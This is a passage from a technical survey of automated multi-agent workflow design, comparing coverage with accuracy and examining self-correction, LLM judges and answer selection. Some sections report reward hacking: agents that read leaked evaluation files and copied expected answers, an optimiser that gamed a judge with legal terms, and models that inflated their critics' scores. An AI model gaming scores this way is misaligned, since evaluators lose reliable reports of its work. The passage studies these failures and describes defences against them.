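This conclusion compares coverage with accuracy, which are different quantities. Coverage counts a question as solved if at least one of five answers is right, even if nobody could tell which one. ScoreFlow's accuracy is measured on the answers it actually gave. Random variation alone doesn't raise average accuracy, because lucky and unlucky runs cancel out. The five repeated runs show this, since their average accuracy is no higher than the best workflow's.

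Even a perfect judge choosing among the five answers from repeated runs would not always match ScoreFlow's accuracy. Coverage, the accuracy of such a judge, is about one point below ScoreFlow's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH. On MATH, perfect selection would add 0.58 points to the average run's accuracy, but ScoreFlow is 1.54 points above that average, so repetition could explain at most 38% of its lead. Repetition could explain at most 43% of the lead on GSM8K and all of it on DROP. HumanEval provides little evidence either way, because the best workflow missed only one of about 131 problems.

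The table does support the more modest conclusion that per-problem design gained very little. ScoreFlow's accuracy was between 0.3 points lower and 1.4 points higher than AFlow's best workflow. On MATH, building and designing took 40 million tokens for ScoreFlow and 31 million for AFlow, not counting the final runs on the test questions. On HumanEval, ScoreFlow used fewer tokens. But AFlow needs no more design tokens for further questions, while ScoreFlow has to write a new workflow for each one.

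### Turning coverage into accuracy

A middle option is to keep several workflows and choose one for each question. *FlowBank* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small network trained to predict which workflow suits a question. It modifies AFlow's search to give more weight to questions that few existing workflows solve, then reduces the 31 candidates to a handful that together cover almost as many questions.

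Their results show how much coverage selection can lose. "Perfect choice" below means picking a correct workflow whenever the bank contains one.

| Bank | MATH, trained selector | MATH, perfect choice | DROP, trained selector | DROP, perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bank | 69.34 | 83.74 | 83.49 | 90.47 |
| All 31 candidates | 68.11 | 92.04 | 82.45 | 96.59 |

Keeping all the candidates raised coverage on MATH by eight points but lowered accuracy by one. With the small bank, Yuan and colleagues scored about five points higher than AFlow's single workflow on MATH (63.99) and about three points higher on DROP (80.26). The gain on MATH was only about a quarter of what perfect selection would have added to AFlow's score. The selector also needs labelled training problems, and they had between 86 and 260 per benchmark.

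Coverage is especially misleading for multiple-choice questions. With four options, five random guesses include the right answer 76% of the time. In each version of their experiment, El and colleagues designed 90 agents that together covered 92% to 94% of their GPQA questions. The chosen agents answered only about 30% correctly on the test.

El and colleagues also found that the designs behaved alike. They recorded which training questions each agent answered correctly, and these records overlapped heavily, generally most when the meta-agent worked from the best earlier designs. High-scoring agents inevitably overlap on this measure because they solve most of the same questions, but a second measure gave similar results. A selector has little to gain from choosing among such similar agents.

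### When a search pays for itself

El and colleagues also asked how many questions a design must answer before it has paid for its own search. Suppose the search costs C, and the new design costs d per question and answers a share p correctly. The existing design costs b and answers a share q correctly. The new design's cost per correct answer falls below the old one's after

n = C / (b × p/q − d)

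questions. If the bottom of the fraction is zero or negative, this never happens. A design that costs 30% more to run must give at least 30% more correct answers before volume can help.

In their experiments, designs found by search usually cost more to run than the hand-made ones. The search broke even on only two datasets, DROP and MMLU, after around 15,000 questions, and only in the version that ignored earlier designs. On the other datasets, no number of uses would have recovered the cost. The 15,000 figure depends on 2025 prices and on GPT-3.5 as the worker, so the formula is more useful than the number.

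The formula also treats a wrong answer as harmless. That makes sense if a reliable checker can reject the answer and ask again, and El and colleagues say their analysis suits such cases best. Otherwise, it is better to put a value v on each additional correct answer. The search then pays for itself after

n = C / (v × (p − q) − (d − b))

questions. Take a made-up case in which a $44 search raises accuracy from 60% to 72% and the cost per question from 1.0 to 1.1 cents. By cost per correct answer, it breaks even after 44,000 questions. If each extra correct answer is worth a dollar, about 370 questions are enough, but if it is worth one cent, the search needs 220,000. C should include the cost of the labels.

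### When a single agent is enough

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with six multi-agent systems, all using GPT-4.1, on ten benchmarks. The single agent, which could use tools and take up to 15 steps, answered 76.7% of the questions correctly. Five of the six multi-agent systems did worse, and one of those five used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent. The sixth, EvoAgent, evolves its agents' prompts and reached 79.7%. About two-thirds of its lead came from one benchmark of reasoning puzzles.

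The averages hide large differences between tasks. ChatEval, a team of debating agents, scored 85% on following detailed instructions, compared with 63% for the single agent, but 4% on competition maths, where the single agent scored 49%. On GAIA, a set of research tasks that require tools, the best team scored 47% and the single agent 38%, although Fu and colleagues ran that test only once.

Teams of agents seem to help most when one pass is not enough. Guo and colleagues found that a generated workflow was about 12% less accurate than a single agent on ordinary benchmark tasks, but did better with the same compute on harder tasks they composed. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, teams of small models averaged 89% on a navigation puzzle that the stronger GPT-5.4 solved only 10% of the time. But GPT-5.4 had a single attempt, so an agent that could check and revise its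 own work would be a fairer comparison.

Even a useful workflow may not need separate agents. In most teams, every agent is the same model with different instructions. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tests whether one agent can play all the roles in a single conversation. The program appends each role's instructions to the conversation, and the model replies with all the earlier text in view. The model can reuse its stored computations for that text, which saves money when the roles share a lot of background.

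The paper also introduces OneFlow, a search similar to AFlow's in which one model proposes improvements and another looks for ways to cut costs. The table shows the average score across six benchmarks and the total cost. GPT-4o-mini ran every workflow.

| Method | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 75.3 | not listed |
| AFlow's workflows, separate agents | 78.9 | $6.28 |
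| AFlow's workflows, one conversation | 77.7 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow's workflows, separate agents | 79.0 | $2.14 |
| OneFlow's workflows, one conversation | 79.4 | $1.71 |

Most of the saving comes from OneFlow's simpler workflows, and merging the agents into a single conversation adds a smaller saving. The single-conversation costs are estimates that assume ideal reuse of earlier computations. When the researchers timed OneFlow on a model they ran themselves, the single conversation took slightly longer than separate calls.

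Merging the agents can lower accuracy. AFlow's workflow for HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine facts from several articles, fell from 72.1 to 68.4, possibly because agents meant to work independently could now read one another's answers. The experiment shows that separate agents are often unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the design step is unnecessary, because all the merged workflows came from a search that used labels.

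One conversation cannot reproduce a team of different models, because the models have different abilities and cannot share stored computations. In a small trial with GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, mixing the two brought little benefit. The mixed team was at most half a point ahead of the best single-model workflow on any benchmark, and two to five points behind on three of the six. The trial tested only one automatically designed team per benchmark, and neither model was much stronger than the other. A team that sends easy steps to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong model could still be worthwhile.

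### A decision rule

The best starting point is a single agent with the tools the task requires. If it does well on a sample of real questions, there is no reason to design anything. These experiments mostly used models far weaker than today's, so a current single agent may well be enough for tasks where those models needed a workflow.

If the single agent falls short, the choice depends on the number of uses, the labels and the variety of the questions:

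| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| A few questions, no labels | Per-problem design for questions where a better answer is worth dozens of extra calls; otherwise a single agent |
| Many questions, no labels | A single agent or a simple hand-made workflow, while collecting labels |
| Many similar questions, with labels | One workflow found by search, if the break-even formula favours it |
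| Many varied questions, with labels | A small bank of workflows with a selector |
| Varied questions that each come with automatic tests | Per-problem design guided by those tests |

With labels, a designer can test the value of variety by running five different workflows once each, running the best one five times, and comparing the coverage. In Wang and colleagues' results for MATH, the different workflows covered 87.0% and the repeated runs 83.4%, which suggests that different questions suit different workflows. On GSM8K, the figures were 97.4% and 96.9%, so a bank of workflows could have added almost nothing. Even if the different workflows cover clearly more, the bank is worth keeping only if its selector beats the best single workflow on problems not used to build either.

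## Getting feedback on a design without an answer key

A loop without labels needs another signal to tell better designs from worse ones. That signal can be useful even if its absolute scores are wrong. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a judge that overrates every output by the same amount. It still ranks the outputs correctly, so choosing the ones it prefers does no harm. Errors that favour one kind of output are more dangerous, because the loop will produce more of that kind.

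### The model's own critique

A language model's critique can catch faults visible in the record of a run, such as an agent that ignored its instructions or two steps that contradict each other. Unlike a score alone, it can also suggest what to change.

A critique is less reliable for judging whether an answer is right. In MAS-ZERO's critique prompt, Ke and colleagues tell the meta-agent to find the cause of the error "if the output is incorrect", but the meta-agent has no answer key. It must work out the right answer or at least recognise a wrong one, and a model that could do this reliably would have little need for a team. In the counting example, a critic whose own answer is 300 would identify the checker that returned 400 as the source of the error.

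The instruction still makes sense when checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, a critic can substitute s = 80 into the hexagon's other two equations without knowing how to derive them. The instruction is circular when checking takes the same reasoning as solving.

### Whether models can correct themselves

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without external feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, reported that self-correction works with reliable external feedback and large-scale fine-tuning. Three 2026 studies of newer models had mixed results.

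Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open-weight models to revise their own answers. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a text), 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that it damages. Then

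change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × d

Two of Zhang's cases show how much depends on a:

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right before revision (a) | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers repaired (r) | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers damaged (d) | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model corrected the same share of its wrong answers as the smaller one and turned far fewer of its right answers wrong, but revision still lowered its accuracy because it had so few errors to correct. Revision breaks even when the initial accuracy is r/(r + d), where r is the share of wrong answers corrected and d is the share of right answers made wrong. For the larger model, this is about 87%. A refinement loop is therefore riskiest when its first design already works well.

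Zhang also compared five revision prompts on BoolQ. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with the neutral one. Prompts that pushed harder for a change added more harmful changes than helpful ones. MAS-ZERO's critique prompt ends with an instruction to improve or revise the design, which may have a similar effect, although the earlier answers remain candidates.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compares revising an answer with generating a new one. On multiple-choice maths questions, revision was not significantly better than a fresh attempt for four of five models, and was slightly worse for the fifth. When the task was to guess a film rating from a review, revision increased every model's error. Human annotators improved on both tasks under the same conditions, going from 83% to 88% on the maths questions. The main experiments used models such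 as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern.

Tao and colleagues argue that rereading a model's first answer cannot reduce uncertainty because that answer adds no new information about the truth. They are right about the information, but a second pass also gives the model more computation, which can help when the question already contains everything needed to answer it.

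Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found large gains of this kind on SAT problems, which involve setting variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Revision raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 35% to 65% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%, and it never changed more than 2.1% of a model's answers from right to wrong. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong. Across BBEH tasks, the average gain tended to be larger where answers were easier to check (correlation 0.65).

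The title of Huang and colleagues' paper now looks too strong, but their warning still holds for many tasks. Models can often correct themselves when the question contains explicit conditions to check against. Stav and colleagues compared revision with a single answer, so their results don't show that revision beats a second independent attempt. The results suggest that a workflow critic will do better with narrow questions, such as whether every fact in the problem appears in some sub-task, than with the general question of whether the output is correct.

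### Agreement between samples

A loop can also run the same sub-task several times and compare the answers. If five runs give five different answers, the instructions are probably ambiguous or the sub-task is too hard.

Checking whether samples agree helps catch random errors but misses consistent ones. In the hexagon problem, all five samples returned the same wrong answer, 123.3. More samples can make a consistent error look more certain. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise. The majority answer is wrong 68% of the time with five samples and 85% with 25.

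Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had language models judge programs without running them. Three judges all accepted the same wrong program 2.4 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

Agreement is also a poor target for redesign because a meta-agent can increase it without making the answers more accurate, for example by lowering the temperature to 0 or letting the agents read one another's answers.

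### Comparing two outputs

A critic can compare the old design's output with the new one's instead of scoring each separately. Ke and colleagues choose MAS-ZERO's final answer by comparing the candidates because they consider this easier than scoring each one. A comparison also cancels out any leniency the critic applies equally to both outputs.

Comparing two outputs cannot reveal a mistake they share, and the better one may still be bad. The judge also has to weigh different faults against each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a contract clause with two faults, a stray semicolon and a 36-month initial term that broke the company's rules. The agent flagged the term, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging the semicolon.

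A model can also compare critiques. In the ensemble that lowered MAS-ZERO's accuracy, the meta-agent chose the best of three critiques. Most of that drop comes from four AIME24 questions, so the harm may be partly chance, but the extra critiques did not improve accuracy.

### Program errors and self-written tests

Running a workflow reveals syntax errors, missing inputs and badly formatted output, but not wrong answers.

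Careless error handling can make even this signal misleading. In the incident where an optimiser deleted its judge's instructions, the surrounding code replaced each missing rating with a default of 3 out of 5. These defaults happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the broken prompt. In the same project, a revised prompt produced correct findings in a different format, which crashed the scoring script and made a good revision look like a complete failure. A loop should therefore record failed runs separately from low scores.

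A model can also write its own tests, which may catch wrong answers as well as crashes. These tests help most when they calculate the result by a different method from the solution's. In the counting example, a test that checks every number from 1 to 1,000 would return 400 and expose the mistake, but a test that calculates 1,000 − 500 − 200 would confirm the wrong answer because it repeats the same error.

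Running code against good tests is much safer than asking a model to read it. In Zhou's experiment, Qwen3-1.7B accepted about 45% of its own programs that failed a hidden set of unit tests. Those tests came with the benchmark, so the result doesn't show how well tests written by the model would work.

### Scores from the environment

Some tasks produce their own score, such as the result of a game or the share of a test suite that a program passes. FlowReasoner uses test pass rates to revise its workflows. Such scores are usually the strongest signal because they depend on what the output does, not on how it looks to a model critiquing it. However, someone had to write the tests or the scoring rule, so these tasks are only partly unlabelled.

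A score from the environment misses whatever the scoring rule leaves out, and agents may find ways to score well without doing the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that agents with access to files found old evaluation results, read the expected answers and copied them. They passed all 47 cases in a contract test. Agents with the same instructions passed 68.1% in a clean environment without tools or old results.

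The cheating was discovered because one of the 47 cases had a mistaken answer that no honest analysis could produce. The project now plants impossible cases, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. Planting one takes very little work and can reveal a leak even if nobody knows how the agents got the answers.

### Predicted performance

The option that takes the least compute is to predict how well a workflow will do without running it. Wang and colleagues, who compared AFlow with ScoreFlow, built SCALE to do this. SCALE starts with a few ordinary AFlow rounds, in which it runs every candidate on the whole labelled validation set. After that, the model that writes the workflows also predicts their accuracy, using their code and prompts, its earlier predictions, and the scores those earlier workflows actually got.

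SCALE then corrects the prediction by running the workflow on 1% to 3% of the validation problems:

score = (1 − α) × predicted accuracy + α × measured accuracy

If the two accuracies are close enough, α is 0 and the prediction doesn't change. Otherwise, α grows with the gap between them and with the share of problems used, up to a fixed limit.

Wang and colleagues compared several scoring methods against the results of full validation runs. Accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.16 is 16 percentage points.

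| Score | Correlation with the full result | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, requested in the design prompt | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Prediction, requested in a separate prompt | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Measured on a few labelled problems | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Prediction corrected by the few problems | 0.52 | 0.16 |

The uncorrected prediction has the smallest error but almost no ability to rank workflows, much as a weather forecast that gives the yearly average every day is seldom far off but is useless for picking out the warmer days. Scores on the few labelled problems rank workflows much better but are very noisy. HumanEval has only about 33 validation problems, so a 3% sample is a single problem and the measured accuracy can only be 0 or 1.

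The corrected score is still too crude to separate designs that differ by two points. Its mean error is eight times that difference, but some of the error may affect all designs equally and cancel out when they are compared, so the correlation is more informative. If scores and errors follow a normal distribution, a score with a correlation of 0.52 would rank the better of two randomly chosen workflows higher about 67% of the time. For two workflows two points apart, this falls to about 57% if the true scores have a standard deviation of five points, and lower if they are more spread out.

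SCALE's final workflows nevertheless scored only 0.61 points below AFlow's on average, and the search used 54% to 83% fewer tokens. The predictions didn't have to be accurate to get this result, because the labelled rounds at the start had already found reasonable workflows, and AFlow's best candidates differ so little that choosing the wrong one barely lowers performance. When Wang and colleagues used the model's confidence as the score, the search produced workflows that got 0% on three of the six benchmarks.

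SCALE reduces the number of labelled runs but still needs labels. It uses the full validation set at the start and part of it in every later round. A loop with no labels could use only the uncorrected prediction, which is almost useless for ranking workflows, and even that prediction relied on real scores from the first rounds.

### When a design fits its critic

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated overfitting to a critic with 23 college application essays. One copy of a model scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. The two copies repeated this for five rounds. Both were GPT-3.5 in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another. Three human graders scored each version with the same criteria, and no grader saw two versions from the same series.

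With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation scores kept rising from both the judge and the human raters. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but the human scores improved in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. The gap between judge and humans was clear when both saw the same number of rounds, and it was wider when both saw three than when both saw one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though with so few essays, a smaller gap could still have existed.

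These models are now old, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a similar problem with commercial models released in 2026. An optimiser found that certain legal terms made the judge more likely to pass an explanation, and it instructed the agent to include them in every one. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

Zhou found the same effect when a model only selected among finished answers. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judged them. As the number of candidates rose from one to 16, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the true pass rate of the chosen programs rose only from 27% to 29%. A design loop selects in a similar way when it keeps the version its critic rates highest.

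Neither study repeats the essay experiment with human graders and a current frontier model, so it is unclear how badly the strongest models are affected. A formula from Zhou suggests when to worry. If A is the true accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and M the share of right answers that it rejects, then

judge's pass rate − true accuracy = (1 − A) × F − A × M

The judge can overstate accuracy by at most 1 − A, where A is the share of answers that are actually right. That limit is five points for a model that gets 95% of its answers right, but 80 for one that gets 20% right. Stronger models therefore reduce the risk on easy tasks, but it returns on tasks that are hard for them, which are also the tasks that most need a team of agents.

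In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) applied much stronger optimization pressure by training a small model on GSM8K without showing it the answers. A copy of the model was given each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was based on the probability the copy assigned to "yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in training with the true labels.

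When training went on much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model's reasoning turned into empty assurances that the answer had to be correct. The same thing happened when four different models judged the answers. Showing the judge the true answer for 10% of the problems prevented the collapse, and showing it for 1% left only a slight decline.

Rentschler and Roberts changed the model's weights over many training steps, while a design loop changes only prompts and code. Five rounds of redesign optimize far less against the critic, so a collapse on this scale is unlikely. A misleading prompt can still do lasting damage if people reuse it.

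### Making the critic harder to fool

The easiest precaution is to give the critic its own context, with the task and the current output but not the earlier discussion. In Pan and colleagues' GPT-3.5 runs, the scores from a judge without the history stayed close to the human graders' scores, but its comments never influenced the essays. The experiment shows that sharing the history distorted the judge's scores, but not that a judge without the history would stay accurate once the author began to optimise for its scores. The runs in which author and judge saw different amounts of history are better evidence on that question, because the judge's feedback did guide the revisions.

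In MAS-ZERO, by contrast, the meta-agent sees the same history when it critiques a design as when it revises it. Ke and colleagues don't report whether this makes its critiques too generous.

Using a different model as the critic helps less than one might expect. Pan and colleagues didn't test this, but Zhou did, by training a small Qwen model to satisfy its own judgement on GSM8K. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the wrong answers after this training than before. A panel of judges from three model families accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all of them had to agree.

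A more effective change was to make the judge write down its own answer before assessing the given one. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the answer but didn't require it to write one down first, compared with 1.2% when the prompt did require this. In the counting example, a critic that first wrote down 400 would be less likely to approve 300.

The improvement was so large partly because the judge was far better at the problems than the answering model. Zhou had prevented the answering model from reasoning at length, so it got only about 20% right, while the judge could solve 93%. The agents in a design loop usually can reason, so the critic has less of an advantage. In the coding experiment, where the answering model could reason, committing first reduced a larger judge's overstatement from 38 to 23 points. It made the smallest judge slightly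 worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that the judge can compare exactly, so it doesn't transfer easily to essays or lesson plans.

For such open-ended work, a critic can at least give its reasons before its score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, this change raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 23 to 28 of 54 code folders, after four rewrites of the instructions had not improved it. The critic had matched 25 with the original instructions, so the net gain was only three folders, and most of the reference ratings came from a model.

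Fixed checks can also overrule the critic. The same project rejects any revision that adds too many examples, tells the agent to read files or breaks the output format, even if the reviewing model approves it. In about 50 rounds, the checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had lowered the measured pass rate, which a loop without labels would not have detected. The project did not run a comparison without the checks, so it is clear that they caught faults but not how much they improved the final prompts.

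The best protection is a few true labels. Rentschler and Roberts let the judge see such labels in the training loop. Zhou hid them from both the model and the judge, and used them only to measure how far the judge's verdicts had drifted from the truth. The labels for these two uses must come from different problems, because a label that helps guide the loop can no longer provide an independent check on it.

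## Choosing the final answer from the candidates

A refinement loop that collects several candidate answers has to return one of them. Returning the last one makes sense only if the candidates keep improving, and they often get worse after a while. In *CC-GSEO-Bench* (2025), a loop revised content for AI search engines over ten rounds, and the model that chose the final version most often picked the fifth. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) describes a loop that kept rewriting answers without checking whether they had improved. The answers grew longer, and the ninth beat the sixth only 40% of the time. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026), agents given longer runs failed some tasks they had solved in shorter ones. Each run started from scratch, so part of this was chance, but a loop that returns its last answer can also lose a correct answer by chance.

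### How MAS-ZERO chooses

MAS-ZERO chooses among its nine candidates (four from the basic blocks and five from the redesigned workflows) in three steps:

1. It ranks the candidates by how often their final answer occurs.
2. It filters out clearly invalid answers, such as one that isn't among the options of a multiple-choice question.
3. The meta-agent reads the remaining candidates, including their reasoning, and selects the most reliable.

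The ranking only puts the common answers first, so the meta-agent can still pick a rare one. Frequency is also a weaker signal here than in an ordinary vote. The self-consistency block's answer counts only once, even though it already combines several samples, and the five redesigns may repeat one another's mistakes because they share a record of earlier rounds.

The filter can throw away right answers that have the wrong format. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct but Unselectable*, give an example with eight candidates from a small model. Three contained no readable answer, three gave A, one gave F and one gave the correct answer, J, so a majority vote returned A. When they repaired the format of unreadable candidates and completed unfinished ones before selection, accuracy on GPQA rose from 5.6% to 19.2%. Random guessing would get 25%, so format must have been a large part of the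 problem. Larger models make fewer such errors, but it still seems sensible to try to repair an invalid answer before discarding it.

The prompt for the third step tells the meta-agent not to solve the task itself, but to compare its chosen answer with each of the others and explain where the others went wrong. Telling it not to solve the task may be a mistake, because Zhou found that a judge approved far fewer wrong answers when it first wrote down its own answer. The prompt also asks for errors only in the rejected answers, which gives the meta-agent no particular reason to check the chosen one.

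### The cost of removing the selection step

Ke and colleagues tested the selection step by removing it and returning the answer from the last round. The table compares the outcome with three of their other results for GPT-4o.

| Answer returned | AIME24 (%) | GPQA (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from all nine candidates | 33.33 | 50.60 | 41.97 |
| Selected from the five redesigns | 12.50 | 48.43 | 30.46 |
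| Last redesign, no selection | 6.70 | 33.83 | 20.27 |
| Plain chain of thought | 8.33 | 45.78 | 27.06 |

The average fell by 21.7 points, the largest drop in any of the ablations, to below that of plain chain of thought. The second row helps explain the drop. Selecting among the redesigns accounts for about 10 of the 21.7 points, and having the four basic answers to fall back on accounts for the rest. On GPQA, most of the benefit came from selecting among the redesigns, while on AIME24 most of it came from the basic answers.

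The 6.70% on AIME24 doesn't match any number of right answers out of 24. It is close to 2 out of all 30 AIME24 problems, so this ablation may have included the six validation problems. The difference hardly matters, because even if both right answers were among the 24 test problems, the score would be only 8.33%.

A more important limitation is that the ablation compares the meta-agent's selection with the last answer, and not with a majority vote over the same nine candidates. So although the ablation shows that the last redesign is a bad choice, the meta-agent's judgement may be no better than a majority vote.

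Ke and colleagues also report that accuracy rises from round to round, which seems to conflict with the poor result for the last round. But their curve starts with the four basic answers, so each point presumably reflects a selection from all the answers collected so far. If so, part of the rise could come from having more candidates to choose from.

### Separating coverage from selection

A method that returns one of its candidates can succeed only if at least one of them is right. Its accuracy is therefore

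accuracy = coverage × selection rate

where the selection rate is the share of covered problems on which the method picks a right candidate. Ma and colleagues point out that this equation is exact.

Suppose 60% of problems have a correct candidate, and the judge picks it in 60% of those cases. The accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If a single attempt succeeds 40% of the time, the procedure does worse than answering once. To match a single attempt, the judge would have to pick the correct candidate in 40/60, or about 67%, of the problems that have one.

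A judge's selection rate means little without the rate for random picks from the same candidates. Many covered problems have several right candidates, so a random pick is often right. Here, if the candidates are on average as good as a single attempt, a random pick is right on 40% of all problems, which corresponds to a selection rate of 67%. A judge with a selection rate of 60% would therefore do worse than chance.

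### The perfect verifier on GPQA

Ke and colleagues also replaced the meta-agent's choice with a perfect verifier, which uses the answer key to identify correct candidates. They report that this would raise MAS-ZERO's score on GPQA to nearly 95%, and they take this as a sign of how much it could gain from better verification. The figure is just MAS-ZERO's coverage with nine candidates.

GPQA questions have four options. Nine random guesses would include the right one with probability

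1 − 0.75⁹ ≈ 92%

so most of the 95% requires no knowledge of science. A program that always proposed A, B, C and D would reach 100% with the same verifier.

MAS-ZERO's four basic blocks were right between 43% and 47% of the time. If every candidate had an independent 45% chance on every question, nine candidates would cover more than 99% of the questions, meaning at least one candidate would be right. Coverage was lower because some questions are much harder than others and the candidates tend to fail on the same ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured this effect on MATH, where a small Llama model solved problems 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts would have covered 96% of the problems if all had been equally hard, but they covered 61%.

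The 95% is therefore very weak evidence about the designs. Coverage on AIME24 would be more informative, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and nine guesses would include the right one less than 1% of the time. A fair test on either benchmark would compare the nine candidates with nine ordinary samples from the same model. Anyone can also run a fixed workflow nine times and give the answers to an external verifier, but Ke and colleagues credit the rival automatic methods with no improvement at all, on the grounds that those methods cannot use one.

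*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as coverage minus accuracy. For MAS-ZERO on GPQA, the gap is about 44 points. Much of it consists of candidates that are correct by luck, which only an answer key could reliably identify.

### Majority vote or a model judge

A majority vote takes almost no extra compute once the answers exist, but it returns a correct answer only when that answer is the most common one. Iyengar reports that the accuracy of voting over a small model's answers to MATH problems stalled near 43%, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, rose to 98%. A judge can choose a correct answer that few candidates share, but it can also reject a correct majority answer.

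Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, compared the two on identical sets of eight candidates, covering about 16,000 questions:

| Selection rule | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random candidate | 42.53 |
| Majority vote | 63.82 |
| Judge's first choice | 69.04 |
| Vote weighted by the judge's ranking | 70.82–70.95 |

In the last method, the judge ranks the k candidates and each one votes for its own answer with a weight of

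(k − i)ᵗ

where i is its position in the ranking. At t = 0 this is an ordinary vote, and a larger t favours the candidates at the top. For example, with eight candidates, t = 2 and positions counted from zero, the weights run from 64 down to 1. Two candidates in the top two places have 113 votes together and beat the other six, which have 91. Values of t from 2 to 4 worked about equally well, so the result doesn't depend on finding one lucky setting.

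The judge's advantage over the vote depended on how often the model got the question right. When more than 62.5% of the sampled answers to a question were right, the judge's first choice did 3.2 points worse than the vote. When the share of right answers was intermediate, it did 7.9 points better. When right answers were very rare, the judge tended to rank wrong candidates above right ones, but it still beat the vote by 6 points because a vote almost never picks a rare answer.

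The judge's lead over the vote also depended on the number of candidates, shrinking from 13.5 points with two to zero with 16. MAS-ZERO's nine candidates fall in the range where the judge still beat the vote. But Ji and colleagues asked the model to consider a different option in each sample, which may have spread the votes more than usual. Their candidates were also independent, unlike MAS-ZERO's redesigns.

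Letting the agents discuss the answers does not reliably replace a good selection rule. In a separate experiment with medical questions, Ji and colleagues had five agents read one another's answers before a final judge decided. Accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 41.1% for a plain vote, but the discussion used more than twice as many tokens. When the most common first answer was wrong and a minority of agents had the right one, the group returned that wrong answer 73% of the time.

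### Which judge, and how many

Comparing candidates directly tends to work better than scoring them one at a time. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examines a judge whose scores correlated moderately with reference scores overall (0.47). When the judge chose among four responses to the same prompt, it achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick. Much of the correlation came from differences between easy and hard prompts, which don't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. The judge also gave tied scores in 67% of comparisons. With two candidates, comparing them directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%.

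This supports Ke and colleagues' decision to compare candidates, but their meta-agent has to compare up to nine in one prompt. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate when picking the best of several candidates than when comparing two.

Asking more judges doesn't always help, because they often make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that on a set of 500 MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one brought no real benefit on those problems, but added 1 to 5 points on GPQA. A more elaborate scoring method that combines many weak judges reached 86% to 93% on the MATH problems, compared with about 81% for ordinary judges, but only 43% on GPQA, less than a single judge call.

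The evidence on whether a model should judge its own answers looks contradictory. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models and found that checking helped least when done by the same model and most when done by a model from another family. Li and colleagues, studying longer agent runs, found that GPT-5 as an outside judge generally did worse than the agents judging themselves, and suggest that models understand their own work better than an outside judge does.

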